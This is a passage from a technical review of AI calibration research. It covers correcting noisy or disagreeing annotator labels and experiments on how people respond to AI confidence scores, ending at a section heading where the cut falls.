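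With several annotators, we can correct each person's labels using their own error rates and then average the results. Hanada and Futami recommend giving more weight to annotators whose corrected labels vary less.

The correction makes the estimate noisier because dividing by b − a magnifies chance variation. At a score of 90%, the annotator in the example would have to label about three times as many nodules to match the precision of true labels. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the annotator would have to label about 70 times as many.

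Binned ECE is also still biased upward after the correction. In one of Hanada and Futami's simulations, three annotators labelled 8,000 cases for a perfectly calibrated model, and the corrected ECE averaged about 0.013 instead of the true value of zero. The correction can also offer little benefit over a majority vote when annotators are accurate and make independent mistakes. The two methods performed about equally well in a simulation with a miscalibrated model.

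### Estimating the error rates without true labels

Usually nobody knows a and b, and with only one annotator, we can't estimate them from the labels. A rate of 77% at a score of 90% could come from a calibrated model and a fallible annotator, or from an overconfident model and a perfect annotator.

Two annotators are enough if we also use the model's scores. The method splits the cases into a low-score group and a high-score group and assumes that each annotator's error rates are the same in both. It also assumes that the annotators' mistakes are independent, so that among malignant nodules, one annotator's miss doesn't make the other's more likely, and the same holds for false alarms on benign ones.

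Suppose that two readers label a large set of nodules with the following results.

| | Low scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 answers "malignant" | 13% | 53% |
| Reader 2 answers "malignant" | 18% | 58% |
| Both answer "malignant" | 8.1% | 46.1% |
| Both, if their answers were unrelated | 2.34% | 30.74% |
| Excess agreement | 5.76% | 15.36% |

The excess agreement arises only because both readers respond to the same truth, so it depends on how accurate they are. We can use it to recover reader 1's error rates in two steps.

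1. Each reader's rate of malignant answers rises by 40 points between the groups. The true rate rises by the same amount for both readers, so they must have the same value of b − a.
2. When the readers have the same b − a, the excess agreement in each group equals (q − a) × (b − q), where q is reader 1's rate of malignant answers. This gives two equations, (0.13 − a)(b − 0.13) = 0.0576 and (0.53 − a)(b − 0.53) = 0.1536. The solution is a = 0.05 and b = 0.85.

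Reader 2's rates are then 0.10 and 0.90, and the true rates of malignancy are 10% in the low-score group and 60% in the high-score group. Statisticians have used this approach since 1980 to assess pairs of imperfect diagnostic tests. The model doesn't have to be calibrated, but the true rates in the two groups must differ. We also have to assume that readers answer "malignant" more often for malignant nodules than for benign ones, because otherwise swapping the two categories would fit the data equally well.

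Without the scores, labels from two readers aren't enough to determine how accurate each reader is. Suppose that half of the nodules are malignant, and that both readers answer "malignant" for 31% of nodules and both answer "benign" for another 31%. They disagree on the remaining 38%, and each reader answers "malignant" for half of those. Reader 1 could be right 90% of the time and reader 2 only 65%, or the other way round.

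Three annotators are enough even without scores. Their answers can form eight patterns, such as "malignant, malignant, benign". The shares of these patterns add up to 1, which leaves seven independent numbers. The unknowns also number seven: a and b for each annotator, and the overall rate of malignancy. To estimate these, a program starts with guesses for the error rates and uses them to calculate the probability that each nodule is malignant. It then re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the results settle. This doesn't guarantee the best fit, so researchers usually try several starting points.

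### How well the correction works

Hanada and Futami tested the method on four datasets about income, credit card default, mortgages and medical care. They treated the original labels as the truth, simulated two to four annotators who made random mistakes, and used the simulated labels to recalibrate six kinds of classifier. The table shows the average ECE against the original labels, which was 0.080 before recalibration. The "fixed bins" method replaces every score with the average label in its bin.

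| Labels used for recalibration | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Fixed bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the noisy labels | 0.148 | 0.120 | 0.101 |
| Corrected labels | 0.063 | 0.025 | 0.014 |

Recalibrating with the noisy labels was worse than not recalibrating. Recalibrating with the corrected labels helped on average, although temperature scaling with them still increased ECE on the medical data. Estimating the error rates did little harm. With two annotators, the measured ECE differed from its value under the original labels by an average of 0.006 when the error rates were estimated and 0.003 when they were known.

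These simulations were designed to satisfy the method's assumptions. Hanada and Futami also tested the method on CIFAR-10N, a collection of 50,000 small pictures that three people each labelled, which was not designed to satisfy them. They reduced the categories to "animal" and "vehicle" and used the collection's original labels as the reference. Each column of the table gives the ECE of the same scores against a different set of labels.

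| Scores | Original labels | Average of the three people's labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Recalibrated with averaged labels | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| Recalibrated with corrected labels | 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.005 |

The averaged labels make the worst set of scores look nearly perfect and the best look terrible. The corrected labels rank the sets correctly without using the original labels. But most cases of mistaking an animal for a vehicle are probably careless slips, which suit the method well because they are close to random. Errors in reading medical scans may be much less random.

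### When annotators share errors

Radiologists who look at the same scan often miss the same cancers. Suppose that human readers all miss the same 15% of cancers at every score, detect the rest, and never raise a false alarm. Three readers would then agree on every nodule, and the estimation method would put their error rate at zero. If 90% of the nodules with a score of 90% were malignant, the corrected rate would be 76.5%. Adding more readers wouldn't help, because they would miss the same cancers.

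Shared errors make estimates of a and b unreliable, but the correction still works if we know these error rates from another source. If biopsies show that the readers detect 85% of cancers, dividing 76.5% by 0.85 gives the true rate of 90%. Biopsy results for even some of the nodules can therefore be more useful than another reader for all of them.

### When error rates vary with the score

Even known label error rates can mislead if they are averages over easy and hard cases. Cancers that are easy for the model to detect are often easy for people to detect too, so human readers may find a larger share of the cancers with high scores than of those with low scores.

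Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 500 nodules a score of 90% and 600 nodules a score of 30%. Readers detect 95% of the 450 cancers in the high-score group but only 60% of the 180 in the low-score group, for an overall detection rate of 85%. They wrongly flag 5% of the benign nodules in each group.

| | Score of 90% | Score of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of malignancy | 90% | 30% |
| Rate of malignant labels | 86% | 21.5% |
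| Corrected rate, using a = 0.05 and b = 0.85 | 101% | 21% |

The model now looks underconfident at the high score and overconfident at the low one. Its measured ECE is 0.10 with the correction and 0.06 without it, so the correction makes the measurement worse.

Hanada and Futami assume there are no such errors, and they didn't simulate them or shared errors, so we don't know how much damage either does in practice. The labels often can't reveal the problem. With three annotators, or two annotators and two score groups, there are exactly as many observed numbers as unknowns, so some set of error rates will usually fit even if the assumptions are false. Four annotators give 15 independent numbers for 9 unknowns, which allows some checks. But none of these checks would expose the invisible cancers, because perfect agreement is consistent with the assumptions.

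### Calibration when annotators genuinely disagree

When a question has no single answer, there are no labeling errors to correct, but the usual way of measuring calibration still gives wrong results. Baan and colleagues first described this problem. They considered an ideal model that outputs the exact distribution of annotators' answers to every question. If 60% of annotators choose "correct" and 40% choose "neither", the model gives those answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

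Researchers usually compare a model's answers with the voted label, the answer most people chose. An ideal model, whose confidence in each answer equals the share of people who chose it, always matches this label. Its accuracy is therefore 100%, but its average confidence is lower wherever people disagree, so it looks underconfident. On about 1,500 ChaosNLI questions, it had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language classifier. The gap is unusually large because the ChaosNLI questions were selected for disagreement among earlier annotators.

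The ECE of 0.25 is right if the question is whether "correct" will win the vote, because a model that can predict this with certainty should give 100%. It should not be interpreted as a measure of how well the model represents human opinion.

For each question, Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probability for each answer with the share of annotators who chose it. Their main measure is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a model gives 80%, 15% and 5% to three answers that 50%, 30% and 20% of annotators chose, the measure is 0.30.

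Temperature scaling looks less effective by this measure than by ECE. For RoBERTa, it cut ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced the average distance only from 0.26 to 0.22. It made both severe mismatches and near-exact matches between the model and people rarer.

Measuring calibration on individual questions requires many annotators per question. With four annotators, the share who choose an answer can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If the true share is 70%, the observed share has a standard error of about 23 percentage points.

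### How voted labels mislead temperature scaling

Tao and colleagues keep ECE but change the labels. They draw a random label for each case from the distribution of its annotators' labels, calculate ECE, and average over 100 draws. A model with zero error on this measure gives 70% confidence to answers that a randomly chosen annotator would agree with 70% of the time. They call the randomly drawn label the "true label", which is confusing because that label may be wrong.

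A constructed dataset of points in three clusters illustrates the problem. Annotators agree about the two outer clusters. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators choose one category and 30% choose another, so the majority label is always the first category. Temperature scaling with majority labels reduced ECE against those labels from 0.0325 to 0.0111, but raised ECE against the distribution of annotators' labels from 0.0626 to 0.0964.

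Temperature scaling made the model overconfident because it was fitted to the voted labels. Every label in the middle cluster was the same, so higher confidence always improved the fit there, although the annotators supported only 70% confidence. The fitted temperature was 0.62, and values below 1 raise confidence. Platt scaling and a binning method failed in the same way, with errors of 9.70% and 9.65%.

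### Fitting scores to the annotator distribution

The simplest fix is to choose the temperature that best fits the share of annotators who chose each label, rather than the majority vote. On CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with about 51 human labels each, this raised the temperature for one image classifier from 2.03 to 3.18, which lowered its confidence.

Tao and colleagues also tested three other repairs:

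- Single-label scaling fits the temperature to one randomly chosen annotator's label for each case. One label says little about a single picture, but if 70% of annotators would choose "cat" for each of 100 similar pictures, about 70 of the single labels will be "cat".
- Dirichlet-Soft is a more flexible correction that replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant. It fits these weights to the annotators' shares.
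- Label-smooth scaling uses only voted labels and the model's own doubt. If the model gives the voted category 80% on average, the method treats each vote as only 80% certain and spreads the other 20% evenly over all the categories.

The table gives ECE against the annotator distribution for two models on each of four datasets.

| Dataset and model | Annotators | Voted labels, temperature scaling | Single-label scaling | Dirichlet-Soft | Label-smooth scaling |
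|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | Real | 4.29% | 1.45% | 1.25% | 1.57% |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | Real | 4.48% | 0.81% | 0.72% | 2.37% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | Real | 10.55% | 2.82% | 2.57% | 4.16% |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | Real | 11.63% | 3.20% | 3.19% | 2.65% |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | Synthetic | 18.72% | 10.09% | 8.35% | 9.34% |
| ISIC 2019, ViT-S/16 | Synthetic | 17.04% | 7.47% | 6.32% | 15.49% |
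| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | Synthetic | 22.25% | 5.07% | 3.94% | 5.05% |
| DermaMNIST, ViT-S/16 | Synthetic | 24.65% | 3.28% | 3.18% | 7.36% |

Dirichlet-Soft reduced the error by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. The improvement came from the labels, not the extra flexibility. When Tao and colleagues fitted the same kind of correction to voted labels, the error was slightly higher than with temperature scaling, at 4.46% for ResNet-50 and 11.55% for RoBERTa-Large.

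Single-label scaling came within 0.6 percentage points of scaling with the full annotator distribution for every model, so developers don't need dozens of labels per case to fit a temperature. Label-smooth scaling is less dependable because a model's uncertainty can differ from disagreement among annotators, and it barely helped on one of the ISIC models.

The skin disease results are much weaker evidence than the others. ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST don't include each dermatologist's diagnosis, so Tao and colleagues simulated nine annotators per picture for ISIC 2019 and five for DermaMNIST. The ISIC simulation starts from the recorded diagnosis and adds misdiagnoses at fixed rates. For example, 73% of simulated dermatologists recognise a melanoma and 14% mistake it for a mole, however difficult the picture is. Tao and colleagues warn against relying on the exact size of the errors on these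 two datasets.

The simulation adds random mistakes to a recorded diagnosis, extending Hanada and Futami's model of label error to more categories. The simulated disagreement therefore consists entirely of errors, yet a classifier that correctly identifies a melanoma with certainty would have to lower its score to 73% to count as calibrated.

### Annotator shares and the probability of being right

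One objection to all these repairs is that the share of annotators who choose an answer isn't the probability that the answer is right. This is correct if the question has a true answer, and the difference can be large. If half of the nodules are malignant and three readers make independent mistakes with a = 0.05 and b = 0.85, then when two answer "malignant" and one answers "benign", the probability of cancer is about 98%, not 67%. These readers miss cancers much more often than they raise false alarms, so the lone "benign" is probably the mistake. Shares can also be too extreme, as when all three readers miss an invisible cancer and the share answering "malignant" is 0%.

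The CIFAR-10N test shows the same thing with real annotators. Recalibrating with averaged labels, which fits scores to the annotator distribution, doubled the error against the original labels. Tao and colleagues count that kind of fit as a success on CIFAR-10H, which contains other pictures from the same collection. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. But a picture of a cat shows a cat even if many people can't recognise it, so the original labels are the better target for most uses.

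Tao and colleagues defend their measure as capturing the overconfidence a user experiences when a randomly drawn annotator label decides whether the model was right. This fits a content moderator whose decisions another moderator will review, but not a patient with a skin lesion, whose outcome depends on the disease rather than on a second dermatologist's opinion.

The objection is much weaker if the question has no true answer, because there is then no probability of being right for the annotator share to misstate. The share is still the probability that a randomly chosen member of some group would give that answer. It is also much more informative than the majority vote, which turns a 51–49 split into a certain answer. But users have to know what the number refers to. Researchers can check the claim that "70% of annotators would call this post offensive", whereas "this post is offensive,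 70%" suggests a fact that may not exist.

The share of annotators who choose each label depends on who the annotators are. Baan and colleagues point out that one population's distribution of labels isn't correct for everyone and may hide subgroups. An even split could mean that everyone finds the question difficult, or that two groups are each sure of opposite answers. A model calibrated to one group of annotators can be badly calibrated to the people who use it.

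A classifier can also decline to answer disputed questions. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to estimate how a crowd would label each text. The classifier abstains if its probabilities are too far from this estimate. The two can be close even when both are evenly split, so some versions also make the classifier more likely to abstain when it is uncertain. On sentence pairs with 100 labels each, the method outperformed existing ways of deciding when to abstain, but it was only competitive with them on hate speech, where most examples had five labels or fewer.

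Most of these methods need the individual annotators' labels, but many datasets include only the voted label for each case. Estimating error rates requires at least two annotators' labels per case, and single-label scaling requires one from a randomly chosen annotator. Researchers who have only voted labels can do neither. They can use label-smooth scaling, but they can't learn from it whether annotators disagreed because of errors or real differences of opinion.

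## Experiments on people who are shown confidence scores

Accurate confidence scores improve decisions only if people respond to them sensibly. To test this, researchers show people an AI's answers with confidence scores and record when they follow the answers. The results seem to conflict, because exaggerated scores have sometimes improved decisions and accurate scores have sometimes failed to.

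Many of these experiments use no AI. The researchers write the answers and scores in advance, and participants believe that a program produced them. Psychologists call this a Wizard of Oz design. It lets researchers set the accuracy of the advice exactly and give every participant the same advice. But the researchers also decide how the scores relate to correct answers, so a script they call "calibrated" may not be calibrated in the usual sense. We can often check this by working through the rules that generated the scores.

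### Accurate scores that didn't improve decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an experiment with a real model and 72 online workers. The workers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts from the 1994 US census such as age, occupation and marital status. Each worker practised on 20 cases and then made 40 predictions. After each prediction, the worker chose between their own answer and the model's, then found out which was right. Half of the workers also saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of 10 that the model is correct on similar people.

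Zhang and colleagues found that the model's probabilities matched the outcomes very well. They then chose test cases by score, taking eight from each ten-point band between 50% and 100%. This changes how common each score is but not how often the model is right at that score, so the scores should have stayed calibrated. The model was right on 75% of the chosen cases, which is consistent with this, since scores spread evenly over that range average about 75%.

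When the score was above 80%, workers who could see it switched to the model's answer much more often than those who couldn't. This was true even for workers who had to decide whether to hand over a case before seeing the model's answer. But the scores did not significantly affect the accuracy of the final decisions.

The likely reason is that the workers had little to add. They were right 65% of the time on their own, and less accurate than the model in every band of scores. Low scores correctly indicated that the model might be wrong, but the workers usually found those cases hard too. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage by hiding marital status from the model, but this reduced its accuracy on ordinary test cases only from 84% to 83%. The experiment was also small, with nine workers in each of eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

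### Exaggerated scores that improved decisions

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately distorted the AI's confidence scores. Participants judged when paintings were made, matched photos to US cities, looked for sarcasm in online comments, or predicted incomes. Each task had 32 questions, each with two possible answers. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the AI's advice as a mark on the same slider, and could then move their own mark. They never found out which answers were right.

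The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. Vodrahalli and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.074 and described the advice as roughly calibrated. This is weak evidence, because the four tasks had only 128 questions in total. With five to ten equally filled bins, even perfectly calibrated advice would have an ECE of about 0.06 to 0.09 by chance. ECE also doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. If the original advice was underconfident, raising its confidence would have partly corrected it.

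To choose the distortion, they first modelled how people respond to advice, using almost 7,900 answers from 246 participants. People changed their response only about half the time, so one part of the model predicts whether someone will move the slider and another part predicts how far. They then searched for the distortion that would lead to the best final answers according to this model. It changes the log-odds of each score p, which are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)):

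new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β

Here p is the confidence in the recommended answer, so it is at least 50%. α stretches the scores, and β sets a minimum. If both are 1, a score of 60% becomes 80% and no score is below 73%. The distortion doesn't change the recommended answer, and if α is above zero it also keeps the scores in the same order, so it affects calibration but not discrimination. The best distortion had a large β, so it raised low confidence scores to high ones.

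Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the distortion on 50 new US participants per task, who saw either the original or the distorted advice. The distorted advice improved accuracy more on nearly all the tasks. In a further test with 50 UK participants per task, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when they combined the results from the two countries (p = 0.009).

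Exaggerating the AI's confidence probably helped because people were ignoring good advice. The advice was correct for 90% of the paintings, while unaided participants were correct for only 64%, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. The benefit was largest on the two tasks where the advice was most accurate. Exaggeration could do harm if the person knew more than the AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues warn that the method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use. They didn't study whether people would adapt to the exaggeration over time.

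### Miscalibration that people didn't notice

In Li, Yang and colleagues' *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an AI's exaggerated confidence made people's decisions worse. The 126 participants decided which of three US cities each photo showed. They did 10 practice tasks and 30 main tasks with a scripted AI that was right 70% of the time. Its confidence scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group, with each score within 15 points of the average. Participants received no feedback.

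Li and colleagues call the 70% group well calibrated, but only in the sense of overall calibration, which is the weakest form. Answers scored at 80% were therefore not necessarily right more often than answers scored at 60%.

The table shows how often participants changed their answer to the AI's when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The last column shows how many percentage points their accuracy improved after they saw the advice.

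| AI's average confidence | Switched when AI was right | Switched when AI was wrong | Improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 30% | 6.5 |
| 70% | 27% | 28% | 11.9 |
| 80% | 27% | 41% | 7.2 |

In these results, overconfidence increased switching only when the AI was wrong, and underconfidence reduced it only when the AI was right. Raising every score by 10 points should make people follow both right and wrong advice more often, so the three scripts may have differed in how well their scores separated right answers from wrong ones, as well as in average confidence.

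Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Most thought the confidence was about right. They had little chance of noticing the problem because they never found out which answers were correct. Even with feedback on the practice tasks, they would have seen an AI with 80% confidence get 7 out of 10 right instead of the expected 8.

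In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave another 126 people feedback on the practice tasks and told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. About 75% of those with a miscalibrated AI now identified the problem, but their decisions didn't improve significantly. People warned about overconfidence switched less often to wrong advice (32% instead of 41%), but also to right advice (20% instead of 27%).

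The warning may have been too strong. Its example was an AI that is right 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and this 20-point gap is twice the real one. A general warning also doesn't help people tell which answers to reject.

### A script in which confidence pointed the wrong way

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a scripted AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study were right on about 26%.

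The AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on eight "calibrated" puzzles but by only 2 points on seven "miscalibrated" ones. The other five puzzles had medium confidence. These results compare groups of puzzles, not a calibrated AI with a miscalibrated one.

Fregosi and colleagues call an answer calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. But calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. A calibrated AI gets about 10 of every 100 answers wrong at a score of 90%, and this definition would count all 10 as miscalibrated.

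In effect, the experiment varied whether following the confidence label led to the right choice. Someone who follows high-confidence answers and ignores low-confidence ones will do well on the "calibrated" puzzles and badly on the others, regardless of the AI's overall calibration.

All the participants also saw the same AI, so nobody worked with a calibrated one. Across the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, the label pointed to the right choice on 8 and the wrong choice on 7, so it was almost useless as a guide. The experiment is good evidence that people take confidence labels at face value, but it doesn't show how much they would gain from a calibrated AI.

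The measures of bias also can't separate the effect of calibration from the effect of high confidence. Fregosi and colleagues calculated how strongly people tended to abandon a right answer for wrong advice. This measure was 0.46 for both "miscalibrated" and high-confidence advice, because both figures count the same cases of wrong advice given with high confidence. It was 0.14 for both "calibrated" and low-confidence advice, for the same reason.

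The puzzles might also explain part of the difference. Every participant saw the puzzles in the same order, with the same answer and label on each. If the "miscalibrated" puzzles happened to be harder, or their wrong answers more tempting, people would have improved less on them whatever the label. Testing more people wouldn't solve this, because the comparison would still depend on 15 puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed items and order may have affected the results. A better design would show each puzzle with high confidence to some people and low confidence to others.

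### Learning to correct the scores

People can learn to correct misleading scores if they get enough feedback. In Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 people watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%, and judged whether the answer was correct. They did this 50 times and found out immediately after each judgment whether they were right.

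The AI was scripted and was right half the time. Its scores followed one of four patterns: standard, overconfident, underconfident or reversed. In the reversed pattern, answers with higher confidence were more likely to be wrong. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| Pattern | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
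| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

The standard pattern looks like a calibrated control group, but it was badly miscalibrated. Li and Steyvers generated the log-odds of each score from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The curve was centred on 1 for right answers (a score of about 73%) and on −1 for wrong answers (about 27%). Since half of the answers were right, we can calculate what a score with log-odds z actually meant by comparing the heights of the two curves at z:

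log-odds of being right = ((z + 1)² − (z − 1)²) ÷ (2 × 0.5²) = 8z

If the scores were calibrated, the log-odds of being right would equal z, the log-odds of the score. Here they are 8z. For a score of 70%, z is 0.847, so the log-odds of being right are 6.78, which is a probability of 99.9%. Rounding the displayed scores lowers this only to 99.8%. The same calculation gives 8z − 8 for the overconfident pattern, 8z + 8 for the underconfident one and −8z for the reversed one.

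| Stated confidence | Standard | Overconfident | Underconfident | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | <0.1% | 77% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | <0.1% | >99.9% | 50% |
| 70% | 99.9% | 23% | >99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% | <0.1% |

The standard pattern has an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.26. It is calibrated only in the weakest sense, which is that its average confidence equals its accuracy (both are 50%). Even the "overconfident" AI was almost always right when it stated 90% confidence.

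Participants therefore only had to find a cutoff above which the AI was usually right, rather than learn what each percentage meant. The cutoff was 50% for the standard pattern, about 73% for the overconfident one and about 27% for the underconfident one. Finding a cutoff is much easier than correcting a typical model's scores. The standard pattern has an AUROC of 0.998, while the best small language model in the earlier comparison of training methods reached 0.863. With a real model, mistakes would appear on both sides of any cutoff, so people would probably learn more slowly.

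Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple formula for how likely a person thinks the AI's answer is to be right:

perceived log-odds = b + w × stated log-odds

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each answer, both numbers change in proportion to how surprising the result was. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69, so participants expected an answer with a 70% confidence score to be right about 77% of the time. At the learning rates estimated for the overconfident group, one wrong answer at 70% would lower that expectation to 69%. By the end, that group's b averaged −1.9 and its w about 2.8, which puts their cutoff at about 66%, fairly close to the best cutoff.

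Participants found the reversed pattern much harder. In this group, 44% of participants judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Their estimated w was close to zero, so they had learned to ignore the scores but not to read them backwards. The reversed scores were still informative, because a reversed scale separates right from wrong answers just as well as the standard one.

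Participants could learn the pattern only from immediate feedback on which answers counted as right, because the two colours actually had the same number of dots and they didn't know how accurate the AI was. All four groups received this feedback, so the experiment can't show how much less people would learn if it were delayed or missing, as can happen to a doctor who may not find out for months, if ever, whether a nodule was malignant.

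### Slow recovery of trust

A few confident mistakes can reduce trust for a long time. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), players judged whether an AI's answers were right and bet up to 10 cents on each judgement. The questions were about fictional facts, so players had to rely on the AI's confidence score. They saw the result after each bet.

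The control group saw 60 ordinary answers. Another group saw 10 ordinary answers, then 5 wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary ones. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. After the confident mistakes, its players earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group. Seeing five right answers with low confidence reduced bets less, and those players earned 4.2 cents per question.

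The players' judgement recovered better than their willingness to bet. After question 40, those who had seen five confident mistakes judged 90% of answers correctly, close to the control group's 92%, but their average bet was still only 5.3 cents, compared with the control group's 6.8 cents. The loss of trust also spread from one topic to the other. When the confident mistakes appeared only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents in that topic and 0.5 cents in the other.

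The AI was scripted here too, and its ordinary answers weren't calibrated, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call them calibrated. The 70% of these answers that were right had scores spread evenly between 45% and 85%, while the wrong ones had scores between 20% and 55%. Every answer above 55% was therefore right, and every answer below 45% was wrong. The expected calibration error works out to about 0.27. The paper reports 0.29%, apparently a misprint for 0.29.

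Players in the control group used these scores very well. They judged roughly as many answers correctly as someone who accepted every answer above 45%, which would give about 91%. But until the five confident mistakes, the AI's confident answers had always been correct. With a calibrated AI, players would have seen occasional confident mistakes from the start, so five more might have done less damage.

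### People's confidence in their own answers

An AI's confidence can also change how confident people are in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people each made 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone, stating their confidence each time.

The AI was a real model. For the middle stage, the researchers selected 40 cases on which it was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.4%. Confidence and accuracy match only on average. Selecting cases by hand can change how often the model is right at a given confidence score, and 40 cases are too few to check for this.

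Participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's during the middle stage and stayed closer after the AI was removed, though the changes from the first stage were modest (0.42 and 0.30 standard deviations). Among participants who received the AI's advice before making a final decision, average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points for initial answers and 3.0 points for final ones.

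This drift made most people's confidence less accurate. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its 80% confidence took them further above their own accuracy. In the first stage, more confident participants had been slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship disappeared in the later stages. The drift could undermine any system that compares a person's confidence with the AI's to decide whose answer to use.

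Li and colleagues (2025) also tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only half of the participants. Participants who got no feedback still had confidence closer to the AI's in the last stage than in the first, but for those who got feedback the difference was no longer significant. Every participant worked with the AI, so we don't know how much people's confidence would have changed through practice alone.

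### How to display confidence

Researchers displayed confidence in several ways in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues used frequencies ("8 times out of 10") because earlier research suggested that people understand them better than probabilities. Fregosi and colleagues used words because people may interpret the same percentage differently. They note that 75% counted as high confidence in one earlier study and medium in another. But words are also vague, and we can't check whether "high confidence" is calibrated until someone defines it as a range of probabilities.

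Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2024 study of medical image diagnosis by Cao, Liu and Huang, which found that the way a model's uncertainty is presented can significantly influence how much people rely on the model.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether people do better if they see the AI's probability for every possible answer. They gave ten visual puzzles to 100 students, in five groups of 20. Students working alone were right on 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups that saw the AI's answer, with or without extra information, were right on 53.5% to 60.5%. The group that saw probabilities did best, but the differences among these four groups weren't statistically significant.

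In a separate experiment, 80 students answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Their accuracy was 48.5% with only the AI's answer, 47.0% with probabilities added, and 72.5% with an explanation written by the AI.

The answers and probabilities came from real models, but Cohen and colleagues selected questions so that the AI was right on exactly six out of ten. The model that produced the puzzle probabilities is right on 88% of its usual test questions. Even if its probabilities are calibrated on those questions, selecting so many of its failures would probably make it overconfident on the puzzles that students saw. On the LSAT questions, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. The results therefore don't show that accurate probabilities would be useless.

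The probabilities for the visual puzzles contained information that students didn't fully use. Cohen and colleagues calculated that using the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well above the second, and the student's answer otherwise, would have been right on 69.5% of the puzzles, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the same probabilities. They calculated this afterwards from the same responses, so the rule might do less well in a new test.

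### Why the results conflict

Exaggerated confidence helped in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment but did harm in the 2024 city-photo experiment. Differences in the quality of the advice probably explain much of this conflict. On the paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people 64%. If their mistakes were independent, the advice would be right in about 84% of disagreements, so persuading people to follow it would usually help. In the city-photo experiment, the AI was right 70% of the time and people 65%. Under the same assumption, the AI would be right in about 56% of the cases where only one of them was, so extra persuasion would help little. The quality of the advice doesn't explain why overconfidence increased switching only to wrong answers.

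The experiments' results also seem to conflict on whether people can correct for miscalibration. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to do so from 50 rounds of feedback on scores that separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. Participants in the city-photo experiment had no feedback or only ten rounds of it, and the scores were miscalibrated by 10 points. The slow recovery in the betting game is hard to compare with these results, because bets depend on how much people are willing to risk as well as how well they can judge the AI.

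Vodrahalli and colleagues raised confidence but kept the order of the scores, so stronger advice was still more likely to be right. Fregosi and colleagues made a very different change in their "miscalibrated" puzzles, where they reversed the order. People can benefit from the first change and suffer from the second, so the results are compatible, although Fregosi and colleagues present theirs as partly contrasting with Vodrahalli and colleagues'.

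It is unclear whether showing people accurate scores leads to better decisions than showing them only the AI's answer. Zhang and colleagues found no improvement, but their workers were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. Cohen and colleagues also found no improvement, but the probabilities their participants saw were often misleading. Neither experiment involved professionals, who might have knowledge that the model lacks.

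The effect of calibration itself is also uncertain. A direct test would show one group a real model's original scores and another group corrected scores, with the answers and the order of the scores kept the same. The researchers would also have to check both sets of scores on the cases that participants see. None of these experiments did all of this. Zhang and colleagues checked a real model's scores but didn't vary their calibration, and the experiments that did vary it used scripts or the averaged answers of other people.

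## When the human and the model hold different information

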